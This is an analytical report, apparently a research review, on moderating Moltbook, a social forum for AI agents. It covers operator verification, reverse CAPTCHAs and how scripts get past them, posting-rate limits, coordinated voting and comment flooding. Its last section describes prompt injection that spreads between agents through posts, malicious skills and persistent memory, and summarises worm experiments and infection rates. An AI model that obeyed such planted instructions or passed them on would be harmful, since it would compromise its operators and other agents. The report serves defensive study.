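On 1 October 2026, about 214,000 of 2.92 million registered agents (7.3%) were claimed, up from 7.1% in June. Moltbook gained roughly 24,000 accounts and 7,000 claims over those months, so operators probably claim newer accounts more often than early ones. Because Moltbook now blocks agents from writing until their owners complete the checks, the number of claimed agents shows how many can take part better than the number registered does.

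#### Agents per owner

In February 2026 the security firm Wiz, which had found Moltbook's database exposed, reported that the site's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners:

1,500,000 / 17,000 ≈ 88 agents per owner

This average doesn't describe a typical owner well. According to Neowin's *What is Moltbook*, one researcher said that his agent had registered 500,000 accounts by itself. If the database counted all of them, removing that operator would lower the average to about 59 agents per owner. The ratio is far lower among agents that wrote something. Li's data contain 55,932 such agents and 18,651 owners, or at most about three agents per owner.

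Fortune (2026) took the Wiz figures to mean that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all", and Wiz described the site as largely humans operating fleets of bots. The ratio of agents to owners supports the word "fleets", but it is weak evidence about whether the agents were autonomous, because someone who owns 88 agents may have set them all running on timers and never typed a post. For a moderator, the ratio matters because a hundred accounts making the same complaint may represent one person.

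A limit on accounts per operator addresses that problem, but only as well as the claim process identifies operators. It hinders the largest fleets of agents most. If each X account can claim five agents, a person who wants 88 agents needs 18 X accounts, which is a nuisance, while a person who wants 500,000 needs 100,000, which is a serious expense.

Account names can help reveal evasion. Li removed numbers and common endings such as "bot" from the names of the first 22,020 agents, then looked for groups of three or more whose names matched. This produced 1,448 groups covering 6,823 agents, or 31%. The largest had 167 members. Some groups are probably coincidences, since 125 agents shared the base name "Gpt", which many unrelated owners might pick. A shared name is a reason to look at two accounts together, but it is too weak to justify a ban.

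### The reverse CAPTCHA

An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve easily and software can't. A reverse CAPTCHA is meant to be easy for a language model and hard for an unaided person in the time allowed. Moltbook introduced one in February 2026. When an account submits a post, it has to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle before time runs out. The puzzle is written in garbled text, which a model reads much faster than a person does.

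The obvious weakness is that a person doesn't have to solve the puzzle unaided. A short script can send the puzzle to a model, return the answer, and then publish something the person typed. Passing the test therefore shows that the account has access to a model, but doesn't show who or what wrote the post.

Xu and colleagues reviewed five open-source reverse CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as decoding text, computing hashes or listing prime numbers, and judged that simple scripts could pass them without a model or any reasoning. Their own test has three linked rounds. In each, the account must read a passage averaging 682 tokens and answer a question about it within 15 seconds. Claude Code, a coding agent, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. The researchers estimated that a person would need at least 148 seconds, mostly to read the passage at five tokens a second.

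No person took the test, though, and someone who skims for the answer might be faster than the estimate, which assumes reading every word. Xu and colleagues report that 18 of 20 agent sessions (90%) stayed within the time limit, but that figure leaves out wrong answers. Some sessions ended early on errors, so the trial recorded only 47 of the 60 timed rounds that 20 full sessions would have produced.

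Adding more rounds doesn't close the loophole either. The paper excludes scripts that only forward text to a model, on the ground that they can't act on the web. But by the paper's own definition, such a script counts as an agent once it can act on the web, and it takes little work to add code that fetches each passage, keeps the earlier ones and submits the model's replies.

Two of the same researchers later pursued a more modest goal in *Proof-of-Agentness*, seeking only evidence that a language model took part in an interaction (Xu and Li, 2026). Their test generates a long report from a private template, with random names and values, and asks a question about it. Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns scored 21% and 4%.

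A script with a 21% success rate is still a problem if the forum allows retries, because ten independent attempts would give it a 91% chance of passing at least once. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the script's chance to about 1%, but the weakest of the eight models would then pass only 61% of the time. The templates also have to stay secret, because anyone who has them could write a script that works out the answers by rule, and every challenge the forum sets reveals a little more of them.

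Deciding how often to test is harder. As Xu and Li acknowledge, a client can use a model to pass once and then run scripts for as long as the permission lasts. Testing every post prevents that, but honest agents then use more tokens. The average challenge used 1,647 tokens, while OpenClaw estimated that a whole check-in in a fresh session uses 2,000 to 5,000. An agent that posts once per visit would therefore use between a third and four-fifths more tokens. A forum could reserve the long test for new accounts and sudden changes in behaviour, and use a shorter one the rest of the time.

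Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour on a shopping site, without setting any puzzle. Across 720 visits by people, scripts and agents, four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on shopping tasks they hadn't seen in training. Their only errors were in telling scripts from agents, which is the distinction a reverse CAPTCHA needs to make. The human test visits came from only four people. The method also uses page events such as pointer movements and scrolling, which an agent posting through Moltbook's programming interface doesn't produce. That leaves mostly the timing of requests, which Xu and Li consider unreliable because it is easy to alter.

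### What posting times reveal

Li's preprint nevertheless relies mainly on timing. Because OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, Li expects an agent left to itself to post at regular intervals, whereas a person may tell an agent to post at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap.

Suppose one account leaves gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the coefficient of variation is 0.02. Another account leaves gaps of 2, 95, 10 and 240 minutes, with an average of 86.75, a standard deviation of 95.7 and a coefficient of 1.10. Li calls accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 autonomous and those with a coefficient above 1.0 human-influenced.

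The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first fourteen days. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. The human-influenced group contains 5,387 accounts, fewer than one in ten of all the agents in the data. These figures don't show how many of the 82% of agents with fewer than five posts were autonomous or human-influenced.

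#### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

A regular schedule for visits doesn't produce a regular schedule of posts, because an agent may visit and post nothing. If it posts with probability p at each visit, independently of earlier visits, the coefficient of variation of its gaps is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71, which puts it in Li's middle group even though no person has intervened. It scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits.

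The site's shutdown at the end of January causes a worse problem. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record has ten four-hour gaps plus one 44-hour gap from the shutdown, its coefficient is 1.51 and the method wrongly labels it human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention correcting for the shutdown. Without a correction, many agents that posted both before and after it are probably in the wrong group.

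Li treats the same shutdown as the main test of the method. All agents lost their credentials, and operators had to set them up again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, against 36.9% overall. But the preprint's headline figure for irregular accounts is 54.8%, and in another passage Li writes that the regular agents came back before the human-run ones. The length of the outage is also doubtful, because Li calls it 44 hours but the start and end times in the preprint are almost 68 hours apart. Even if the 87.7% is right, an early return shows only that an operator was paying attention, not that the operator wrote the posts.

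Other signals do not support the timing labels. Li's first version, dated 7 February and based on 91,792 posts, reported that timing agreed with independent evidence from content and ownership. The revised version, dated five days later and based on more data, found no significant association with either. Li now argues that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, but the timing labels still lack outside support. The study also has no set of posts whose true origin is known. Li acknowledges this and discloses that the work was produced in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools.

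#### Why regular timing doesn't show choice

Regular gaps between posts are decent evidence of automation, but they don't show who decided on the content. A person can write fifty advertisements and have a script post one every four hours, with no model involved. An operator can also tell an agent to promote a certain token at each check-in, and the agent will do so on a regular schedule. EveMolty, by contrast, wrote its own posts but had to wait until a reporter was free to approve them, so its timing would probably look human.

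Moderators can use how regularly accounts post to find scheduled accounts and compare them with one another, but this regularity is almost no evidence of whether an agent acted independently.

### The dispute over the viral posts

In the posts that made Moltbook famous, agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion and proposed a private language. Some observers saw this as emergent behaviour, which arose from agents reading and answering one another without anyone planning it. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that one person's agent created the religion, Crustafarianism, and built a website for it. An agent's complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us" led others to suggest a language only agents could read.

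A few posts also have some connection to real events. *Best Of Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, looked into a story that an agent called Emma told about its past with its owner. Other agents doubted the story, but it matched a Reddit comment that the owner had written eight months earlier, which also gave the assistant's name. The blogger couldn't tell how the agent had "remembered" this, or whether the owner had suggested the post.

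Others thought people had staged the agents' posts, and they were clearly right about some of the best-known examples. According to Slashdot's *Moltbook, Reddit, and The Great AI-Bot Uprising That Wasn't*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, noticed that people marketing AI messaging apps had shared screenshots of agents seeming to want such apps. Platformer reports that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake, including one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. But fake screenshots don't show how the real posts on Moltbook came about.

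Li tried to answer that by tracing six viral themes to the first account that used the relevant keywords. None of the six began with a clearly regular account, and Li concludes that the famous posts were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The finding is weaker than it sounds. Two of the six accounts could not be classified by timing. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as regular, so four picked at random would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first post to use a keyword also need not be the one that set off the trend. For the consciousness theme, the search found a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

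Li also notes that the themes faded after the restart, as they would if people had been sustaining them. Hostility to humans fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and in that case Li points to the platform, whose skill file invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. If a theme can fade for that reason, or because the novelty wore off, the decline doesn't show that people were behind the posts.

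The phrase also shows that there are possibilities besides staging and emergence. The platform's instructions suggested topics, and the models had learned from a lot of science fiction. Willison thought the agents were just playing out scenarios from their training data. One thread can combine several of these influences, as when an operator asks for a manifesto and forty agents reply unprompted.

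Nobody can tell from the public record how most of these posts began. The evidence is in the operators' private logs, which would show what each agent had been told before it posted. A moderator rarely needs to know a harmful post's origin before removing it, but the origin affects what to do next. Suspending an operator's agents makes sense if a person dictated a scam, but if an agent picked the scam up from another post, its operator may be a victim who needs a warning.

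### Agent identifiers

Several researchers have proposed identifiers for agents that would work better than usernames. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3, and giving anyone who deals with that instance access to information about it. They model this on aircraft identification, in which an ID picks out one particular Boeing 747 and lets people look up facts about all planes of that type. They think IDs are most warranted for systems that can have large effects, for instance by moving money or contacting people.

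*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists what such an ID might carry, including certifications and a system card, which is a developer's description of a model and its testing. After an incident, investigators could use the ID to learn about the agent involved, and a platform could act against only the agent causing harm rather than everything its operator runs.

A forum would have to decide what counts as one agent. An OpenClaw agent may start a fresh session at every check-in, and its operator can swap the underlying model while keeping the same name and memory files. If the forum identified agents only by session, a ban would stop working at the next check-in. If it identified them only by account, moderators couldn't tell when the model had changed. Recording both seems sensible, so that moderators can sanction the account and use the session records for investigations.

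*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which refer to an agent anywhere on the internet. A Moltbook username is local, so an agent banned there can join another forum without being recognized. If agents had global identifiers, forums could share bans.

Identifiers show who is responsible but leave the other two questions open. Under Web Bot Auth, which websites already use, an agent signs its requests and the site checks the signature against a registered public key. Xu and Li point out that a script can use that signature just as well as a model can. If someone steals an ID, the record also points to the wrong operator.

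The main objection is privacy. A permanent global ID would let anybody link what an agent does on different sites and, through the agent, learn a lot about its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. An agent with access to its owner's email is an attractive target, and a public ID would make it easier to find again.

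An identifier needn't reveal everything to everyone. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an identifier may point to a particular agent or just indicate that some agent was involved, and only certain actors need to see it. A forum could show readers an "agent" label and a name used nowhere else, and keep the operator's contact details for its own staff. This makes casual tracking harder, but it creates a store of private details that attackers will want. Moltbook exposed agent owners' email addresses within days of opening. A forum that asks only for a working contact address would expose less in a breach, but would have less information for tracing an operator who stops answering.

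## Limiting posting volume, votes and coordinated campaigns

An operator who passes every admission check can still flood a forum. Most people post little because writing takes time, but an agent can generate a post with a few hundred tokens every few minutes, all day, and thousands of other agents may read each one when they next check in. High volume is a safety problem even when every post is harmless, because the busiest accounts determine much of what other agents read, and warnings and corrections become harder to notice.

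*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, October 2026 version) puts Moltbook's recent traffic at roughly 10,000 new posts a day. At that rate, an account that posts 400 times a day would have, on average, one of the 25 newest posts at any time.

Most feeds rank posts, and ranking can favour posts that already draw replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a post's upvotes correlated with its number of comments (r = 0.317) but hardly at all with its length (r = 0.063). They suspect a loop in which early upvotes move a post up the feed and more agents then comment on it, which brings more upvotes. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) offers a similar explanation, although the longest posts in its data averaged 15.8 upvotes and the shortest 3.0, so length may matter more than the weak correlation suggests. Neither study tested the loop directly. Votes may also increase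 posting volume, since agents in *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over a month, posted more after receiving many upvotes.

As a result, comments are very unevenly distributed. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, 0.49% of posts hold about 62% of all comments. Average upvotes grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a thread with ten times as many comments gets about 6.2 times as many upvotes. On Reddit the exponent is about 1, so such a thread would get about ten times as many. The researchers found that downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes and contentious content did not explain the difference. A ranking that counts replies will therefore promote the largest threads more strongly than one that counts votes. Downvotes make up only 0.31% of all votes, too few to correct either ranking.

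### How a few accounts came to dominate

The Brazilian magazine EXAME collected 24,538 posts through Moltbook's public interface for an analysis published on 2 October 2026. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in its June to September sample, while the ten most active accounts wrote 6% during the viral phase early in the year. One account, neo_konsi_s2bw, wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 recent posts.

Moltbook's public limit is one post per 30 minutes, or 48 a day. An account called vina averaged 410 posts a day, about 8.5 times the limit. EXAME could not tell whether Moltbook had exempted such accounts or wasn't enforcing the rule. Moltbook should publish a list of any exempt accounts with the reasons, and fix its enforcement if that is what failed.

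Posting at this rate began before June. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days in April and May, or about 426 a day. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), one agent wrote 10,235 posts over 60 days, or about 171 a day. If the half-hour limit applied in those months, it was already failing or had many exceptions.

The jump from 6% to 52% probably has another cause too. De Marzo and colleagues counted nearly 124,000 active agents a week at the peak and fewer than a tenth of that later, so accounts that kept posting gained share as others left. Enforcing the limit would still make a large difference. If EXAME's sample reflects the whole site, the ten accounts write about 5,200 of the 10,000 daily posts. Under the limit they could write at most 480, and their share would fall to about 9%.

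Very active agents also change the communities they post in. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics over roughly Moltbook's first two weeks. The most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the Moltbook texts and 13.5% of the Reddit texts. Among the agents, 33.8% wrote in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit authors.

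The team then trained a classifier to guess from the wording which community a text came from. It was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. When they excluded everyone who wrote in more than one community, accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit. So the Moltbook communities resembled each other largely because the same agents were writing in several of them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the five communities were a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit, which alone makes overlap more likely.

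To keep a security forum on topic, a moderator could limit how many communities an account may post in each day. This would most restrict agents that answer questions on many topics. The limit would also have less effect on Moltbook today, since 80% of the posts in EXAME's recent sample were in a single general community.

### Limits on posts and comments

A limit of one post per half hour barely restricts most honest agents. Moltbook's documentation now recommends a visit every 30 minutes, according to EXAME, so an agent that follows it can still post on every visit. The limit does hinder agents with a good reason to post in bursts, such as one that reports software faults as they appear. A daily allowance of 48 posts, usable at any time, would suit them better, but it would also let an attacker publish all 48 within a minute.

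Post limits alone miss most of the flooding, which happens in comments. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts, 0.8% of the total, that bots had flooded with about 10 million comments, around half of all the comments the researchers had stored. In Li's data on the first weeks, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments. *No Human's Land* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) removed the 6.8% of agents that repeated themselves most, which cut 26.7% of the collected posts but 84.7% of the collected comments.

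I would be odd, then, to cap posts and leave comments free.

A comment limit also slows agents caught in a loop of replies to each other. But it interrupts real exchanges too, and an agent that helps newcomers would reach the limit sooner than most.

An operator can multiply any per-account limit by adding accounts. Someone with 88 agents, the average that Wiz reported in February, could publish 4,224 posts a day without breaking the half-hour rule. That is over 40% of Moltbook's current traffic. If the platform knows who runs each agent, it can instead give each operator one allowance to share among all their agents. This would restrict people who run several useful agents, because ten agents sharing 48 posts a day get about five each.

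When operators hide which accounts are theirs, a platform can look for signs that accounts belong together. Zhang and colleagues used four: identical text under different names, posting at the same times, similar names, and replies to one's own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign, but only 20 showed three or more. To compare timing, the team divided the number of ten-minute windows in which both agents in a pair had posted by the number in which either had. Unrelated agents whose software runs on the same schedule could score highly by accident. Replies to one's own posts are even weaker evidence, because the 1,183 agents with this sign would include any that answered questions under their own posts. A single sign is therefore not enough evidence to make accounts share an allowance.

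A limit per network address works without knowing who owns an agent. It is most useful against a large fleet on one machine and least useful against an operator who pays for many addresses. It also penalizes honest agents that share an address, for instance in an office or on a hosting company's server. Only the platform can estimate how many agents share one, since the public data researchers have collected contain names and X handles but no addresses.

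### Waiting periods for new accounts

A waiting period limits a new account to reading for its first few days, or starts it on a smaller posting allowance. This makes it less attractive to register a new account after a ban, but it mostly burdens brief visitors. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, 28.7% of agents posted exactly once, and an operator trying out an agent for an evening may not return after a week's wait.

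The rule suits an established forum better than a new one. The two spam campaigns described in *When Agents Talk* took place when Moltbook was three days old, so a wait long enough to stop them would have kept every agent on the site from posting. By October, only a few tens of new agents became active each day, and a moderator could check that many by hand.

It also matters when the wait starts. Most of Moltbook's registered agents have never posted or commented. If the wait runs from registration, an attacker who holds old, unused accounts can skip it. Starting the wait at an account's first vote or comment prevents this, although a patient attacker can still prepare accounts in advance.

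### Votes and the 96.64% figure

The best-known figure on Moltbook's votes is that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. It comes from *Toward AI Agent Behavior Research*, in which Wang, Luo and Bai (2026) analysed 70,033 posts with 1.71 million upvotes. The other 63,000 posts shared about 57,000 upvotes, an average of less than one each. The paper is dated 31 January, three days after the launch, so the figure describes the site's opening days. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeat it, with credit, in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*.

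Other counts vary widely. The table uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all members have the same amount and 1 when one member has everything. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measures upvotes per account instead of per post.

| Source | What it counts | Gini | Share at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and Bai | Upvotes per post, opening days | 0.982 | Top 10% of posts: 96.64% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | Upvotes per account | 0.992 | Top 1% of accounts: 97.0% |
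| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | Upvotes per post | 0.68 | Not given |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Upvotes per agent | 0.90 | Top 1% of agents: 43.5% |
| *No Human’s Land* | Comments per post, without repetitive agents | 0.61, later 0.75 | Top 10% of posts: 43.4%, later 54.6% |

A few accounts probably explain much of the extreme early concentration of upvotes. In *Let There Be Claws*, excluding the 16 accounts with the most upvotes lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.992 to 0.837. Wang, Luo and Bai propose that agents with similar criteria independently choose the same posts. That may be part of the explanation, but a feedback loop in the ranking or mass voting by a few operators would produce the same pattern in the vote totals.

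Their comparison with people is also doubtful. They compare 0.982 with the values of 0.20 to 0.60 that are common in human social and economic systems, but attention on human forums can be far less equal. *No Human's Land*, on which all three also worked, reports a Gini coefficient for comments received of 0.77 on Moltbook after ten days, compared with 0.64 on Reddit after ten days and 0.90 after five years.

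Vote weighting means counting some accounts' votes more than others'. Karma, the running score that an agent earns from votes, would be a poor weight on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relation between an agent's karma and how active it had been on the site (r = 0.050). Weighting by karma would let accounts like the top five control the ranking. Those five agents held 551,000 points between them and had written an average of ten posts each.

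Weighting votes by account age or claimed status is safer, though honest newcomers' votes then count for less. A platform could also count all votes from one operator on a post as a single vote, which would barely affect honest operators.

### Bursts and near-identical posts

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared posts that received coordinated activity with other posts from the same community and period. By default, it counted activity as coordinated when at least five agents acted on the same post within ten minutes. The coordinated posts drew 506% more engagement over five days and appeared 243% more often in snapshots of the feed.

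The first number partly follows from the definition. A post qualifies only if several agents respond to it quickly, while 72% of the posts in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* got no comments. Feed appearances are better evidence, though they rest on 31 snapshots taken about ten and a half hours apart. The method also provides little evidence about votes. The data set has 158,924 recorded actions, almost exactly the total of its posts and comments, so few of them can be individual votes.

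The detector also caught accounts linked to Moltbook's maintenance, so a moderator who suspended every account it flagged would have suspended the platform's own. When the team excluded these accounts, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the gain in feed appearances fell from 243% to 105%.

A platform can give bursts of replies less weight in its ranking without accusing anyone. Suppose the ranking adds up the square root of the number of replies in each ten-minute window. A hundred replies in one window then add 10 points, while the same hundred spread evenly over 20 windows add about 45. The typical episode in *MoltGraph* lasted around four minutes, so a rule like this would reduce its effect considerably. It would also slow urgent news that moderators want to spread quickly. The most discussed post in the data set, with comments from 895 different agents, was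 a warning about unsafe skills.

Copied text is easier to catch. De Marzo and colleagues applied two tests for flooding to posts with at least five stored comments: whether fewer than half of the comments are unique, and whether the number of different authors is less than a fifth of the number of comments. Used on its own, the second test would wrongly flag two agents that exchange twelve comments while fixing a bug, because two is only 17% of twelve. The first test can flag agents that greet every newcomer with the same sentence, and an attacker can get past it by having a model reword each copy. Comparing meaning rather than exact wording catches more reworded copies, but also flags more honest agents that report the same event. When the detector is wrong, showing similar posts as one entry in the feed does less damage than deleting them.

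### Signs that limits are failing

Anyone can test a posting limit by sorting each account's public posts by time and counting them over every 24-hour period. On Moltbook, a count well above 48 means the limit has failed or doesn't apply to that account, and the platform should be able to say which. Counts that stop at 48 suggest the limit works, but if several accounts with similar names all stop there, one operator may have spread a campaign across them.

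The share of posts from the ten busiest accounts is worth tracking weekly, along with the number of posts they wrote and the number of other active accounts. The two counts show whether the share rose because the busiest accounts posted more or because other accounts stopped posting.

Unusual comment totals that recur across threads are a useful clue to flooding. De Marzo and colleagues found flooded threads with 505, 1,005, 1,505 or 2,005 comments and attribute these totals to rate limits in Moltbook's interface. If they are right, the limits stopped the bots only after hundreds of comments in a single thread.

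An observer can also measure how long spam marks take to appear on Moltbook by collecting the same posts from its public data every hour. A thread's growth slows roughly in proportion to its age, so a mark that appears a day late comes after most of the audience has left.

Gaps in the public data affect these tests differently. Since June, De Marzo and colleagues' crawler has captured only about 85% of new posts. An account that appears to comply with the posting limit may therefore have exceeded it, but any violation found in the data is real. Errors in ownership data can either hide a violation or suggest a false one. *MoltGraph* links all ten of the most-discussed agents to the same X account, which is more likely a fault in the data than evidence that one person owns them all. Vote totals show sudden jumps but not who voted, so only the platform can confirm that a group of accounts is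 voting together.

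## Stopping harmful instructions from spreading between agents

A posting limit restricts the account that writes a harmful message but does little once other agents repeat the message from their own accounts. Some Moltbook posts seem intended to spread this way. *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, describes attacks that a person or an agent appears to have built to target other agents. SecurityWeek reports that another security firm, Permiso, found agents instructed to carry out prompt injection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts in 72 hours that carried injections for AI readers.

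An instruction spreads in four steps. An agent reads a post during a check-in, and its model treats part of the post as an instruction. The agent then follows the instruction, saves it to its files, or both. Finally, it repeats the instruction where other agents will read it. An agent can do damage without spreading the instruction, for example by opening a harmful link and never mentioning it. Another agent can pass the instruction on even though its own software blocked the harmful command. Moderators therefore need to look for both damage and copies of the instruction.

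### Posts, skills and memory

Instructions spread between agents through posts and skills, and can stay in an agent's memory between visits. Posts are the easiest to control because moderators can see and delete them. Instructions in posts also lose force and detail when models rewrite them. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a test attack that passes from one OpenClaw agent to the next, and followed it for up to five hand-offs. The attack lasted an average of 3.0 hand-offs when agents wrote out the instruction in their own messages, because each rewrite made the text vaguer and less commanding. It averaged 4.1 hand-offs when agents shared a link to a fixed web page and 4.8 when they recommended a skill.

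#### Malicious skills

A skill has more authority than a post because an operator installs it for the agent to follow. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the skill format defines no boundary between instructions and other text. A skill file has a short header and a longer body. The model reads the body only when it uses the skill, but the header can influence the agent as soon as the skill is installed, so the header is more important to review. An otherwise harmless skill can also fetch a web page that an attacker controls.

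ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish. In February 2026, the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a larger scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) credits that number to Koi instead. Later reports raised the total to 1,184 malicious skills, and *ASTELD* attributes 354 of them to one publisher.

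These totals overstate the number of different attacks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but counted a skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 607 of 703 malicious skills (86%) asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Most delivered ordinary malware, although a few, including one called moltbookagent, tried to redefine the agent's identity and goals. A scanner tuned to fake prerequisites would do well on this collection but could still miss those few.

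*MalSkills* (2026) reports a much lower share. Its scanner flagged 620 of 150,108 skills in seven registries, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the total. Part of the gap is because Koi examined a single marketplace during a campaign. The 400 also exclude any malicious skills the scanner missed. None of these figures measures how many agents installed a malicious skill or recommended one to others.

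#### Why deleting the post is not enough

Deleting a post does not remove copies of its instructions from agents' memory files. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates this persistence with an attack that adds an invented rule to an agent's memory. The agent kept following the rule in later conversations without the attacker, and by then the rule's source was hard to trace.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured how long such changes last. In 90 trials, they restarted the infected agent five times, and the planted text was still in its configuration every time. Agents carried out the planted instruction on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had reached them. When an agent on a forum posts a new copy of an instruction long after it last saw the original, this suggests that the instruction survives in its memory.

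### When a message keeps spreading

Whether a message spreads or dies out depends on R, the average number of new posts that each post carrying it leads to:

R = agents that read a post × share that follow it × new posts per follower

If 200 agents read a post, 1% follow its instructions and each follower writes one new post, R is 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. The average number of new copies doubles at each step, reaching 1,024 at the tenth. If faster removal then halves the readers to 100 and better models cut the share that follow to 0.4%, R falls to 100 × 0.004 × 1 = 0.4. Each original post then leads to an average of about 1.7 posts, including itself, before the message dies out.

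The calculation assumes that every copy reaches the same number of new readers and persuades the same share of them. In a small population, R falls as a message spreads because fewer agents remain who haven't seen it. Audiences also differ widely. In early 2026, some posts stayed at the top of Moltbook's ranked feed for more than 17 days, while most new ones disappeared within minutes. R is also an average, so a chain with few copies can die out by chance. Even at R = 2, about one chain in five would die out if every agent responded independently.

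Memory can change R the most. If each follower saves the instruction and repeats it once a day for ten days, each writes ten new posts instead of one, and R rises from 0.4 to 4. A moderator who counts only what agents do during the visit when they first read a post would miss this increase.

An R below 1 also doesn't prevent direct harm. At R = 0.4, an attacker who publishes 100 separate posts can expect about 67 agents to follow the instruction, and can publish 100 more the next day.

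A platform can estimate R from its own records by checking which copy of a message each agent fetched before repeating it, then counting how many new copies each earlier copy led to. It should leave out the most recent copies until their readers have had time to respond. It should also exclude agents that quote an attack to warn others, and accounts that an attacker controls through leaked keys, since those accounts can publish the same message without any agent being persuaded.

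Measuring how many agents follow a post's instructions is harder, since most leave no public trace. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang et al.) describes a safer way to do it. An account on Moltbook hid a harmless instruction in a post, asking any agent that processed it to reply with a code word and its username. A platform could do the same from time to time and divide the number of replies by the number of agents that fetched the post. It would need to vary the instruction, because agents may learn to recognise the test.

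### What infection experiments found

#### The first experiments, in 2024

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents, all running the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5. In each round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair questioned the other. The researchers placed a specially altered image in one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all the agents were infected and produced harmful text.

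Their mathematical model leads to a similar spreading condition. Let β be the chance that an infected agent passes on the image when it asks the questions, and γ the chance that it loses the image in any round. The agent asks the questions in half of all rounds and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so

R = β / (2γ)

and the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the infected share settles at 75%. Agents in the simulation recovered only when newer images pushed the harmful one out of a full memory. Cleaning memory therefore reduces R by increasing γ, even if agents remain just as easy to infect.

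*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied text messages among 10 to 50 agents running GPT-4o. One compromised agent infected all of a group of ten by turn 4.7 and all of a group of twenty by turn 6.3. The spread depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only its three highest-scoring memories, and the score included a model's rating of each memory's importance. The model rated the harmful message 1.94 out of 10, and the message disappeared after three turns. When the message included text that manipulated the rating, the model rated it 10 and it spread to every agent.

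#### Newer models

The AgentWorm tests used unmodified OpenClaw software and five models that were current in early 2026. Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the instruction to its configuration, carried it out after a restart and passed it on. Attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Attacks through skills succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web links. Repeated attempts helped the attacker, who had up to three per trial. Against Kimi-K2.5, they raised the success rate from 22% to 40%.

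The study estimated an R of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying these success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent per cycle. In its simulation of 40,000 agents, cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle still left 37% to 58% infected. With one contact per cycle and an average success rate, the same amount of cleaning ended the outbreak. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how often agents interact, which the study didn't measure.

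*Share-Borne AI Virus* calculates R from observed infections. Its agents worked for different people and couldn't message one another, but their users exchanged files. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and had each infected agent send its new files through an outside service, which inserted a clean copy of the instruction. They ran this in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 agents. On average, the planted goal reached 38% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

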